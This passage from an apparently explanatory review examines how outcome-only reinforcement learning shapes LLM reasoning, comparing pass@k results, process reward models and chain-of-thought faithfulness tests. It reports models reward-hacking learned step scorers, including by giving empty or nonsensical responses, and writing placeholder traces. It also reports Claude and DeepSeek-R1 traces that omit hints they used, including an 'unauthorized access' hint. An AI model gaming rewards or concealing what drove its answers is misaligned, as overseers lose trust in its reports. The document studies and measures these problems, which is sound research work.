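| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Nearly all of the benefit for new problems came in the first 150 steps, during which pass@256 fell by less than one point. Over the next 300 steps, pass@1 rose by 16 points on the training problems but only 3 on the new ones, and pass@256 on the new problems fell by more than 4 points. Much of the narrowing may therefore come from training too long on a small set of problems. R1-Zero was trained for about 10,000 steps on tens of thousands of questions, and Yue and colleagues leave open whether a model trained longer and on a larger scale could overtake the base model.

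They also found that a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once, while the trained version solved 19, all of them among those 23. On a sample of programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model did not solve.

A further test used perplexity, a measure of how surprising one model finds a given text. For a response of T tokens it is

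exp(−(1/T) × the sum of the log-probabilities of the tokens).

The trained model's responses had low perplexity under the base model, meaning the base model was already likely to write such text, though this test covered only two problems. By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, or trained on its traces, scored well above its base model at every number of attempts. DeepSeek had also found an advantage for distillation. A 32-billion-parameter model scored 72.6% on AIME 2024 after imitating R1 and 47.0% after reinforcement learning of its own.

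Yue and colleagues conclude that current RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already reach, but does not add new ones. Even if they are right, the practical gain is large, because users usually want one answer to a question, and a right answer among 256 attempts is useful only if there is a way to recognise it.

### Counting only valid reasoning

With enough attempts, a model can also be right by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Yue and colleagues allowed 1,024 attempts on AIME, and that many blind guesses would have a 64% chance of including the right answer.

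Wen and colleagues argue that this makes pass@k a poor measure of reasoning. Their replacement, CoT-Pass@K, counts a response only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. If d is the number of such responses among the n samples, the estimate becomes

CoT-Pass@K = 1 − C(n − d, K) / C(n, K).

If only one of the four correct answers among the earlier ten responses has valid reasoning, CoT-Pass@1 is 0.10, while pass@1 is 0.40. For five attempts, pass@5 is 0.98 but CoT-Pass@5 is 0.50, because 126 of the 252 ways to choose five of the ten responses leave out the one with valid reasoning.

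Wen and colleagues applied the new measure to Qwen2.5-32B and to a version of it trained with an improved form of GRPO. The trained model did better at every number of attempts up to 1,024, but on ordinary pass@k the base model eventually caught up. They also repeated this kind of training and found, consistent with their theorem, that correct reasoning became more common from the earliest stages, including on questions outside the training set.

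The result depends on how the reasoning is judged. Reading thousands of traces by hand is impractical, so Wen and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model as the judge and confirmed its reliability with manual checks. Even a small error rate matters when there are many attempts. If a base model reaches the right answer by bad reasoning in 50 of its 1,024 responses, and the judge wrongly accepts 5% of bad reasoning, there is a 92% chance that it accepts at least one of the 50. Such errors would help the base model, so they can't explain the trained model's advantage. Wrongly rejecting good reasoning might explain it, because base models often write untidy, incomplete solutions, and a judge that requires complete reasoning could reject some that a patient reader would accept.

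Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection about luck. They read every trace that led to a right answer on the hardest solvable problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. The base model had at least one valid trace for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. For AIME 2024, they first removed problems that the model could sometimes guess without reasoning. Among the hardest remaining problems, the base model had a valid trace for five of six, leaving aside one unclear case, and the trained model for four of six. The base models also overtook the trained ones on programming problems, which are a better test because it is nearly impossible to pass a full set of tests by guessing. The evidence from code is mixed, though, as Wen and colleagues point to another group's work in which a trained model kept its lead on newer programming problems even at 1,024 attempts.

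Reading traces by hand is also less reliable than it sounds. Yue and colleagues print a trace that they selected as an example of correct reasoning by the base model. The problem is about 900 residents of a town and which of four things they own. After several false starts, which it identifies as failures, the trace reaches the right equation. It then adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924, when the sum is 2,024. Next it subtracts 437 and twice 234, which come to 905, but it writes 805. Both totals are 100 too low, so the errors cancel and the trace ends with the correct answer of 73. This is the egg problem again, in an example the researchers chose by hand. A strict judge would fail this trace, but a reader checking whether the model had found the right method would probably pass it.

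The disagreement is therefore partly about what to count. Yue and colleagues ask whether a usable solution appears anywhere in a model's output, and their hand checks suggest that for the base model it usually does. Wen and colleagues ask how readily a model produces reasoning that is correct throughout, and training improves that measure. Both findings can be true. The evidence for the stronger claim, that RLVR can't take a model beyond what its base model can do, comes mainly from short training runs with models of at most 32 billion parameters.

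*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) suggests one way past the limit. It uses pass@k to find problems at the edge of a model's ability, gives the model guidance from a teacher on those problems, and then applies reinforcement learning. This raised both pass@1 and pass@256 for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek base models. Since the new reasoning came from the teacher, the result fits Yue and colleagues' finding about distillation at least as well as it contradicts their finding about RLVR. Yu and colleagues found in 2026 that answer-only training does not reliably make small models' reasoning more sufficient or more causally important, but Wen and colleagues measured a different property, the reasoning's validity.

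### Gains from random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Rulin Shao, Stella Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO but assigned rewards at random. Its accuracy on 500 MATH problems still rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 when they rewarded correct answers and 24.1 when they rewarded matching a wrong answer. Random and wrong-answer rewards often failed to help Llama and OLMo models.

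Shao and colleagues trace the gain from random rewards partly to the clipping in GRPO, which most implementations apply token by token. Without clipping, the random updates should cancel out, because a coin-toss reward gives right and wrong answers the same expected advantage of zero. With ε at 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 reaches its upper limit at 0.012. For a token with a probability of 0.9, the limit would be 1.08, and since a probability can't exceed 1, the upper limit never affects it. Over many random updates, this favours whatever the model already tends to write. Qwen2.5-Math tends to write Python code in its reasoning, without running it, and its answers are more accurate when they include such code. The share of responses with code rose from 65% to over 90%. Strengthening such a habit would help only models that already had it and were more accurate when they used it,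 which would explain the failures with Llama and OLMo.

Mingqi Wu and colleagues offered another explanation in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, also from 2025. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of MATH problems, and it completed the rest word for word more than half the time. It had evidently seen many of the problems before, so training may simply have made it better at recalling the solutions. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards reliably improved accuracy. *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, from January 2026, supports this explanation by locating a group of middle layers in the network that trigger the recall of memorised solutions. The two explanations are compatible, since amplifying what a model already does would also amplify recall.

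Both sides of the pass@k dispute relied heavily on Qwen2.5 models and on public mathematics problems. A memorised solution would raise a base model's pass@k, and it might also pass a check of its reasoning, because a copied solution can be valid. Yue and colleagues' results with Llama and with recent programming problems are less likely to be affected by memorisation.

R1-Zero had a different base model, and DeepSeek removed from its training data about six million mathematical texts that overlapped with test problems, though it acknowledges that paraphrased versions could have remained. The results with Qwen2-Math-7B are harder to attribute to memory. On AIME 2025, a competition held months after that model's release, DeepSeek's trained version scored 18.1%, compared with 4.6% for Alibaba's instruction-following version.

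## PRM800K and its successors: rewarding individual steps

The obvious remedy for training only on final answers is to reward the steps as well. Researchers had tried this before R1-Zero, and DeepSeek tried it early in R1's development but abandoned it. The results are hard to compare because "process supervision" can mean imitating worked solutions, using a step scorer to choose among finished solutions, or using step scores as a training reward.

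### Two experiments with human labels

In 2022, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared the two kinds of supervision using a 70-billion-parameter model and the school math problems in GSM8K. They trained one version of the model on final answers by having it write many solutions to each training problem, then training it to imitate those that ended in the right answer. They trained another version to imitate complete solutions written by people, which counts as process supervision because every step is an example to copy.

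Each version then wrote 96 solutions to every test problem. The researchers chose one solution per problem, either by majority vote on the answer or with one of two trained scoring models. The first was trained to predict whether the final answer would be right. The second was a process reward model trained on human step labels for 1,560 solutions.

| Training | Choice among 96 solutions | Wrong answers | Flawed reasoning among right answers |
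|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers only | Outcome-trained scorer | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation | Outcome-trained scorer | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning with the outcome-trained scorer | Outcome-trained scorer | 12.7% | 3.4% |
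| Imitation, then reinforcement learning with the process reward model | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

With majority voting, the two kinds of training gave similar numbers of wrong answers, but flawed reasoning was much more common after training on answers alone. The paper's abstract reports a larger fall in flawed reasoning, from 14.0% to 3.4%, but this compares different models and doesn't isolate the effect of process supervision. The 14.0% comes from earlier work with PaLM, a Google model nearly eight times the size of the paper's own, which was given only a few worked examples in its prompt. The 3.4% comes from a model whose reinforcement learning used the outcome-trained scorer.

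The figures for flawed reasoning are also noisy. People graded 200 solutions with right answers per model and often disagreed. The 19.8% would be 7.9% if both graders had to find an error and 31.7% if one was enough. The corresponding range for the imitation model is 4.8% to 18.0%, which overlaps with it. When Uesato and colleagues trained the imitation model further on final answers, wrong answers fell from 22.3% to 20.2%, while flawed reasoning went from 11.4% to 12.1%, which was not a significant change.

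The researchers also found, surprisingly, that the outcome-trained scorer's step-by-step predictions agreed more often with human step labels (85%) than with the answer labels it had trained on (77%). They suspect the scorer learned to check steps because recognising a bad step is easier for a model than working out the answer internally. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics.

Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI collected far more labels, on harder problems, for *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). Their dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 model-written solutions to 12,000 problems from MATH. Annotators labelled a step neutral if it was correct, reasonable in context and easy to verify, positive if it also moved the solution forward, and negative otherwise. They knew the right answer but did not see a reference solution. Seeing one might have biased them towards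 its method.

The labellers stopped at the first negative step, which in the egg trace would be the false multiplication. This kept the comparison with outcome supervision simple, because both kinds of label give the same information about a fully correct solution, and step labels add only the location of the first mistake in a wrong one. When choosing solutions for labelling, OpenAI also favoured those that the current scorer rated highly despite a wrong answer. In a small-scale test, this was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as choosing at random.

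The process reward model estimates the probability that each step is correct, and a solution's score is the product of these probabilities. Ten steps at 95% each give a score of 0.60. If one of them drops to 10%, the score falls to 0.06. Twenty steps at 95% each give only 0.36, so this scoring method also favours short solutions.

For each of 500 test problems, the solver wrote 1,860 solutions. The process reward model's top choice had the right answer for 78.2% of problems, compared with 72.4% for an outcome-trained scorer and 69.6% for majority voting. The two scorers had been trained on different solutions, so OpenAI repeated the comparison on a smaller scale with identical solutions, using labels from the large process reward model instead of human annotators. The scorer trained on step labels still did better at every quantity of data. On recent physics, calculus, chemistry and mathematics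 exams, the scores were 72.9% for the process reward model, 63.8% for the outcome-trained scorer and 61.3% for majority voting.

Lightman and colleagues attribute the difference between their result and DeepMind's to the amount of labelling. A few step labels work about as well as many answer labels, and with enough of them, step labels work better. But OpenAI used the scorer only to choose among finished solutions, not to train the solver, so the experiment did not test whether step rewards make a model reason better. OpenAI also measured success by the final answer, so a chosen solution could count as a success despite a flawed step.

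### Labels from repeated completion

Human labels are expensive. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, used the answer key instead. To label a step, they gave the solution up to and including that step to a second model, the completer, which finished it eight times. An answer check then counted the successes. There are two ways to turn the count into a label:

soft label = completions with the right answer / 8

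hard label = 1 if at least one completion has the right answer, and 0 otherwise

Suppose six of eight completions succeed from the text just before a step, but only one of eight succeeds from the text just after it. The soft label drops from 0.75 to 0.125, which suggests the step is bad. The hard label stays at 1 because one success is enough. Wang and colleagues trained on hard labels, which needed no changes to the usual training software, so their method would have marked this step as good.

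Marking the step as bad requires a rule for how large the drop must be. *AutoPSV* (2024) uses such a rule, although it takes its before-and-after estimates from a scorer trained on outcomes. It computes the relative change, which for the numbers above is (0.125 − 0.75)/0.75, or −83%, and marks the first error where the drop is large enough. Hard labels also depend on luck. If the true chance of success after the step is one in eight, at least one of eight completions succeeds 66% of the time. All eight fail about a third of the time, which gives the same step the opposite label. Both kinds of label are still common, according to *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026).

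More completions would reduce the noise, but they would not prevent the mislabeling that occurs when a completer repairs mistakes. Given the line "15 boxes of 12 eggs make 170 eggs", a good completer may write that 15 × 12 is 180, subtract 20 and reach 160. If five of eight completions do this, the false step gets a soft label of 0.625 and a hard label of 1. A completer that never checked earlier work would subtract 20 from 170 and reach 150, which would expose the error. The labels can therefore get worse as completers get better at backtracking, which became more common during R1-Zero's training. A sound step in a very hard problem can also get a 0 because the completer can't finish the problem.

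Noisy labels can still be useful. When Wang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with step rewards, its accuracy rose from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. Training with rewards from a scorer trained on outcomes raised accuracy to 81.8% and 31.3%, about two points less on each test.

Alibaba's Qwen team had less success. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained process reward models on labels from three sources and gave them two tests. In ProcessBench, the model must find the first wrong step in a solution or declare that there is none. Its score, F1, is the harmonic mean of its accuracies on flawed and flawless solutions. In the other test, the model picks the best of eight solutions, and its pick is judged only by the final answer.

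| Source of step labels | Training examples | ProcessBench F1 | Right answer, best of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated completion | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| A language model as judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

Human labels worked best for finding errors but worst for picking answers, though the differences in picking answers were small and simple majority voting beat all three with 66.2%. Zhang and colleagues explain the reversal by noting that the solver often reaches right answers through flawed steps, so a scorer that tolerates those flaws does well when only the answer counts. They also found that many existing process reward models often gave their lowest score to the line with the final answer, which suggests that the models had shifted towards judging answers. A scorer's success at choosing among solutions, which was OpenAI's measure,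 is therefore weak evidence that it can check steps.

To fix this, they kept a solution only if the completions and the judge model agreed on where its first error was. About 40% of the data remained, and training on it gave roughly the same ProcessBench score as training on all of the judge's labels.

### Why DeepSeek gave up step rewards

*DeepSeek-R1* lists process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts and gives three reasons, which *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarises. Steps are hard to define in general reasoning, and judging whether an intermediate step is correct is also hard. A learned step scorer also "inevitably leads to reward hacking" and has to be retrained, which complicates the process.

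Steps became harder to define as traces got longer. The Qwen team could split its models' tidy solutions at blank lines, but a trace from a model like R1-Zero contains abandoned attempts, repeated calculations and corrections. If everything after the first mistake counts as wrong, such a trace fails even when the model retracts the mistake in the next line and makes no others.

Later experiments support the objection about reward hacking, though perhaps not the claim that it is inevitable. In *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025), the process reward kept rising during training while the task success rate peaked and then fell. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes a cruder failure, in which the model learned to give empty or nonsensical responses that the scorer rated highly. That failure disappeared when the researchers kept PRM800K's solutions but replaced its human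 labels with labels from a scorer trained without human labels, so how easily a model can exploit a scorer depends on how the scorer was trained.

The way step scores are combined also matters. A model can increase its reward by adding trivial correct steps if the scores are summed, or by leaving steps out if they are multiplied.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) isolates the effect of a scorer's mistakes by using permission rules, where a program can check exactly whether the stated reasons are right. Models learned to exploit scorers that were too lenient, while scorers that were too strict only weakened the training signal. The paper recommends erring on the strict side. The largest model tested had only 4 billion parameters, and the numerical estimates did not carry over from one setup to another.

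### How much outcome data can teach

Step labels might not be worth their cost if answers alone contained enough information to learn from. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie proved a result of this kind in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (ICML 2025).

Imagine n recorded solutions of H steps each. Every step has a true reward, but the learner sees only each solution's total. From a set of N candidate reward functions, it picks the one whose step rewards come closest to adding up to the recorded totals. The theorem concerns the average total reward of any new policy, meaning any other way of choosing steps. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's estimate of that average is off by at most a constant times

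H^(3/2) × √(C × log(N/δ) / n).

Quadrupling the number of solutions halves this bound. Doubling the number of steps multiplies it by about 2.8, which takes eight times as much data to offset. Outcome data is not much harder to learn from in the sense that the extra data needed grows as a power of the solution's length, whereas a cruder analysis would allow it to grow exponentially.

The proof assumes that the outcome is the sum of the step rewards, that the true reward function is among the candidates, and that the recorded solutions cover the steps the new policy would take. C measures this coverage as the largest ratio between how often the new policy takes a particular step in a particular situation and how often the recorded policy did. For a language model, the situation is all the text so far, and hardly any long text occurs twice, so C could be enormous. C would be just as large with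 step labels, so the comparison between the two kinds of data still holds, but the bound may be too loose to guarantee much.

The theorem also does not establish whether the steps are valid. An answer check records a total reward of 1 for the egg trace. A reward function that gives 0 to the first line and 1 to the second fits this total perfectly, and so does one that gives ½ to each. The theorem bounds the error in the average total but does not determine which split is right. If the true step reward measured validity, the total for the egg trace should have been 0, and the answer check would have supplied false data.

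Jia and colleagues also prove that when completions can be run, an optimal step reward is the advantage, the change in the chance of success that a step causes. In the earlier example, it is 1/8 − 6/8, or −0.625. Rewarding the chance of success after the step, as a soft label does, can lead to worse results. This supports the rule about drops, but "optimal" here refers to the total reward. A false step that the completer always repairs does not change the chance of success, so its advantage is zero.

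The paper concludes that any performance gap between step and outcome supervision probably comes from the algorithms, not from a lack of information in the outcomes. This is plausible for answer accuracy and consistent with R1-Zero's scores.

### Rules that check each step

Some fields have written rules for intermediate decisions, so a program, rather than a learned scorer, can check each decision a model writes down. *Beyond Outcome Verification* (Pronesti, Belz and Hou, 2026) applies this to medicine, where reviewers assess how likely each clinical trial is to be biased before doctors pool the results of several trials. Guidelines set out the criteria for this assessment and how the individual judgements lead to the overall rating.

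Pronesti and colleagues call their method Verifiable Process Reward Models, or VPRM. Models trained with it had F1 scores up to 6.5% higher than models trained with an automatic check on the final rating alone, and up to 20% higher than the best existing models. The step decisions also agreed better with the final rating.

This meets all three of DeepSeek's objections, since the guidelines define the steps and a fixed program is harder to fool than a trained model. It is harder to extend to the parts of a judgement that the rules don't settle, and few kinds of reasoning come with a checklist. A program can easily confirm that a rating follows from the checklist answers, but confirming that the model has understood a trial report correctly may take a human reader.

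### Putting the answer check in charge

Where no such rules exist, one can keep a learned step scorer but limit its influence. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) addresses the questions from which a model learns nothing under GRPO because all its sampled responses are wrong. Before training, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had no correct samples for 41.7% of MATH problems and 79.2% of problems in a harder set. After one epoch of GRPO, the shares were still 39.3% and 77.5%.

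VeriGate follows ordinary GRPO whenever a group contains both right and wrong answers. It turns to the process reward model only when all the answers are wrong. Each step is then credited with its own score plus the scores of all the steps after it:

c_j = r_j + r_(j+1) + … + r_S,

where S is the number of steps. The method subtracts the average of these sums over the whole group and divides by their standard deviation. Suppose one wrong response has step scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, and another has 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1. The sums are 1.8, 0.9 and 0.1 for the first response and 1.2, 0.3 and 0.1 for the second. The average is 0.73 and the standard deviation 0.63, so the second step gets an advantage of +0.27 in the first response and −0.69 in the second. Ordinary GRPO would have given both steps zero.

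Agrawal and colleagues report that average accuracy on six benchmarks improved by about 20% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 12% for a 7-billion-parameter one. They also prove that a model gains nothing by raising all of these sums by the same amount or multiplying them by the same factor.

Other ways of gaming the reward may still work. The sums get smaller towards the end of a response, so if every step scores 0.5, the method rewards the early steps and penalises the last ones despite their equal scores. Adding steps with decent scores also raises the credit of every earlier step. And the method relies on the scorer for the hardest problems, where it is least reliable. The paper's charts show that the scorer gives low scores to many correct solutions in the harder problem set.

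PROGRS, a method by Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, uses step scores for every group but adjusts those of wrong answers. It adds up two terms for each response:

A = A_outcome + λ × S.

A_outcome is the usual advantage from the answer check, S is an overall score based on the process reward model, and λ sets the weight of S. For wrong answers, PROGRS first subtracts the average S of all wrong answers to the same question, so that as a group they get no bonus for sounding fluent.

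In the paper's example, the model has to find the largest value of a fraction with four variables. It assumes without justification that all four are equal and gets ¾, but the true maximum is (1 + √5)/4, or about 0.81. The rest of the reasoning is orderly, so the response gets a process score of 0.736. The average for wrong answers is 0.643, and the response's bonus is the difference, 0.093. The response therefore gets more reward than the average wrong answer despite its unjustified assumption, but the bonus is too small to outweigh the answer check.

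The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B this way with eight responses per question. It scored 74.9% on MATH-500 and 59.0% on problems from the 2023 AMC, a competition for school students. A method that rewarded only final answers, with sixteen responses per question, reached 69.7% and 52.0%.

Step checks can also filter out answers that are right only by luck. *PRIME* (2026) combined the answer reward with a check on the consistency of the reasoning, using OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as the verifier. The average accuracy of Qwen3-8B-Base after training rose from 37.1% to 41.7%. For programming, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes Posterior GRPO, which rewards the quality of the reasoning only if the final program is correct.

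These results weaken DeepSeek's case against step rewards, at least for small models. However, the headline figures for VeriGate, PROGRS and PRIME all measure final-answer accuracy. A rise in accuracy doesn't show that more of the steps are valid, as the DeepMind experiment showed in 2022.

### Learning to check steps from verdicts alone

DeepMind's outcome-trained scorer had learned to check steps by accident. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) tried to produce this effect deliberately in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, TIPS, trains a verifier that reads a solution it did not write, reasons about it in writing, labels each step as valid or invalid, and then gives a verdict on the whole solution. The reward is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 otherwise. The step labels earn no reward of their own, but training makes them more probable along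 with the rest of a successful response.

One solution in the paper evaluates 0 raised to a very large power. It cites the rule that any positive number to the power of 0 is 1 and concludes that the answer is 1. A small Qwen model, before any TIPS training, identifies that the solution has the rule backwards, marks that step as invalid and rejects the answer. Training on verdicts should reinforce this kind of step checking where it makes verdicts more accurate.

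Fan and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking on 3,200 solutions labelled only as right or wrong, which raised its ProcessBench F1 from 60.3 to 85.2. By comparison, the Qwen team's model trained on PRM800K scores 56.5, Claude Opus 4.7 scores 79.3 when simply asked to judge, and OpenAI's o1-mini scores 87.9. Writing out the reasoning seems essential. AutoPSV, which also learns from answer labels but gives scores without any written reasoning, reached only 28.6 with the same 3,200 examples and a similar Qwen model.

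The paper supports this with a lower bound on how much the verifier's reasoning must contain about the validity of the steps, measured in bits:

information about the steps ≥ H(D | R) − H_b(P) − H(D | Y, R).

The first term is the uncertainty about the right verdict D before the verifier starts writing, given its initial representation R of the problem and solution. The second is the uncertainty that corresponds to the verifier's error rate P. The third is the uncertainty about the verdict that would remain given the correct step labels Y. For instance, if both verdicts are equally likely at first (1 bit), the verifier is wrong 10% of the time (0.47 bits) and the step labels would leave 0.1 bits of uncertainty, the reasoning must contain at least 1 − 0.47 − 0.1 = 0.43 bits about the steps.

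The effect should therefore weaken if the verifier can guess the verdict from superficial features, if training fails to make its verdicts accurate, or if valid steps and right answers are only weakly correlated. The paper adds that a weak model may be unable to express what it needs in step-by-step reasoning. Gains were indeed smaller on tasks in which software agents search the web or use tools, where the same Qwen model's accuracy at finding the first error rose from 43.7% to 49.1%.

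Lucky solutions are a problem for TIPS as well. If the labels come from checking the final answer, the egg trace is labeled correct, and a verifier that rejected it for the false multiplication would lose its reward. In mathematics, such cases may be rare enough not to matter.

*OPV* (Wu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) points out that ProcessBench is also limited because its solutions come from models that do not write long traces and tend to make elementary mistakes. Most strong models already score above 90 on it when they only have to judge whether a solution contains an error.

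Wu and colleagues built a verifier for long traces. A language model first condenses the trace into a short list of steps, leaving out failed attempts and repeated calculations, and the verifier then looks for the first error in the list. Condensing the trace avoids the difficulty of defining a step in a rambling trace and makes the work manageable for human experts, who annotated more than 40,000 condensed solutions. The experts worked mostly on cases where repeated runs of the current version of the verifier gave different results.

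On a new test with harder errors, the 32-billion-parameter verifier scored an F1 of 83.1 for detecting whether a solution contained an error, compared with 76.3 for Alibaba's much larger Qwen3-Max-Preview. For locating the error exactly, the verifier scored 74.7 and Qwen3-Max-Preview scored 67.3. The researchers also ran the verifier on a public collection of DeepSeek-R1 solutions whose final answers had passed a check, and estimated that about 7.0% of them contained flawed reasoning.

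That estimate applies to the condensed solutions, not the original traces. If the summarising model silently corrected 170 to 180 while condensing the egg trace, the verifier would have no error to find.

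## The Stanford and Anthropic tests: does the written reasoning produce the answer?

Even if a verifier confirms that every step of a trace is valid, the model may not have used those steps to reach its answer. It may have reached the answer before writing the trace, or taken it from something in the prompt that the trace omits. In 2025 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, tested for such omissions by giving models hints and checking whether their traces mentioned the hints. In April 2026 Yu and colleagues at Stanford cut traces short to test whether the answers depended on them.

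### Measuring causal importance and sufficiency

To measure causal importance, Yu and colleagues stop a trace after each of its tokens in turn and make the model answer at once. Lanham, Chen and colleagues, in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, had introduced early answering as a test in 2023, and the Stanford measure turns it into a single score. Let p_k be the probability of the model's eventual answer after only the first k tokens of the trace, and p_T the probability after all T tokens. Then

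CIR = (1/T) × [JS(p_1, p_T) + JS(p_2, p_T) + … + JS(p_T, p_T)].

JS, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, measures how far apart two probabilities are:

JS(p, q) = H((p + q)/2) − (H(p) + H(q))/2,

where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the uncertainty, in bits, about an event of probability p. The divergence is 0 when p and q are equal and 1 when one of them is 0 and the other is 1.

Suppose a trace has four tokens. The probability of the model's answer is 0.1 after each of the first two tokens, 0.5 after the third and 0.9 at the end. The divergences from 0.9 are 0.53, 0.53, 0.15 and 0, so the CIR is 0.30. If the probability had been 0.85 after the first token and 0.9 from then on, the CIR would be about 0.001, because the trace would have barely changed the probability.

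The score also depends on how early the useful part comes. If a model does all the necessary work in the first tenth of its trace and spends the rest double-checking, the CIR can't be much more than 0.1, even though the model needed that first tenth. A low score therefore shows only that most of the trace was unnecessary.

Sufficiency is simpler to score. The reader is GPT-4o mini, which sees the trace without its final answer:

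SR = 1 if the reader gives the same answer with the question as without it, and 0 otherwise.

If three out of four traces pass, the average SR is 0.75. The idea grew out of work on training models to write for a weaker reader. The formula is even more permissive than it looks because it compares the reader's two answers with each other, not with the model's answer. In the egg trace, a reader who trusts the 170 gets 150 both times, so the trace passes even though the model answered 160.

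### What answer-only training did on 40 tasks

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on 40 kinds of puzzle from ReasoningGym, a collection of tasks that a program can generate and mark. The tasks included rotating grids of numbers, small sudokus and geometry, with 20,000 training examples for each. Causal importance (CIR) fell on 19 of the 40 tasks, and its final value was below 0.1 on 18. Sufficiency fell on 17.

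Some of the traces had become almost empty. For futoshiki, a number puzzle with inequality signs, the trained Qwen model wrote only that the player needs to solve the puzzle to find the right numbers. A Llama model trained on the same task wrote "reasoning process here", the placeholder from its instructions.

Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. Sufficiency fell on 63% of the tasks with smaller gains. Tasks with vague traces before training usually had vague traces afterwards.

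The likely explanation is that the model could learn many of these tasks without written reasoning. To test this, the researchers trained separate models to answer directly, with everything else unchanged. On tasks where both measures ended below 0.15, the models that wrote traces were on average about 5 points less accurate than those that didn't. Where at least one measure was high, writing a trace added about 18 points. This fits Wen and colleagues' theorem, in which rewarding right answers favours sound reasoning only if sound reasoning makes right answers more likely.

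Mathematics was an exception. On the hardest level of MATH, training raised accuracy from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. Yu and colleagues print a trace from this experiment to show how much more detailed the reasoning had become. The problem asks for the area of the region where y is at least |x| and at most 3 − |x|, which is a square with diagonals of length 3, so its area is 4.5. The trained model instead describes a triangle with two corners outside the region, gives it a base of 6 and a height of 1.5, and gets 4.5. The reasoning is wrong, even though a reader can recover the answer from it and the answer may well depend on it.

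The models had between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and their traces could not exceed 1,024 tokens. Model size may affect sufficiency, which generally improved during training in the 7-billion-parameter model. In that model, causal importance still ended near zero on some tasks.

### Example traces and added rewards

Yu and colleagues tried two remedies. For the first, they had OpenAI's o3-mini write out solutions, as if teaching a student, to eight tasks on which CIR and SR had both been close to zero. They trained Qwen to imitate these solutions, leaving out the final answers, and then ran the usual training on outcomes. Without any examples, CIR ended at about 0.05, SR below 0.1 and accuracy at about 30%. With 64 examples, CIR reached about 0.4 and SR about 0.65. With 512, SR rose further, to about 0.75, but CIR did not. Accuracy after training with the larger sets was between 50% and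 63%. Even two or eight examples helped noticeably.

The other remedy needs no examples. It adds one of the measures to the reward:

reward = outcome reward + α × SR,

or the same with CIR and a weight β. Training on either measure generally raised the other as well, and accuracy stayed about the same as with the outcome reward alone. With α at 1, a wrong answer with a sufficient trace earns as much as a right answer with an insufficient one, so it is somewhat surprising that accuracy held up. A model could also raise SR cheaply by copying the question into its trace. When the researchers deleted paraphrases of the question before testing, most of the concern went away, because SR had still improved.

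Neither reward checks whether the steps are right, and some of the printed traces are more concrete but no sounder. One task asks for the smallest number of swaps that makes a string of ones and zeros alternate. A model trained with the SR reward works out that both possible patterns need 10 swaps, then concludes that the minimum is −1 because the two numbers are equal. A model trained with the CIR reward fills two lists with unexplained numbers and answers 557. These rewards seem to work against empty traces, but they would need to be combined with a check that the steps are valid.

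### Anthropic's hints

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* points out that a trace can be necessary for the answer and still omit part of what produced it. Cutting the trace short won't reveal the omission. Anthropic looked for such omissions by asking models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. Some hints were neutral, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured option A. Others were more troubling, such as a message telling the model that it had gained unauthorized access to the system, giving an answer, and saying that the model could decide whether to use it. The hinted answer was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. If a model used the hint, a faithful trace would mention it.

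Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. For the more troubling hints, the figures were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. The traces that left out the hint were on average substantially longer than the ones that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

Anthropic expected that rewarding right answers on harder problems would help, because a model that relies more on its trace might write more of what matters into it. To test this, it trained an earlier version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on difficult mathematics and coding problems. The rate of mentioning hints at first rose, by a relative 63% on MMLU and 41% on GPQA, but then levelled off at 28% and 20%, and much more training made no difference. If those gains are measured from the start of training to the plateau, the rates began at roughly 17% and 14%.

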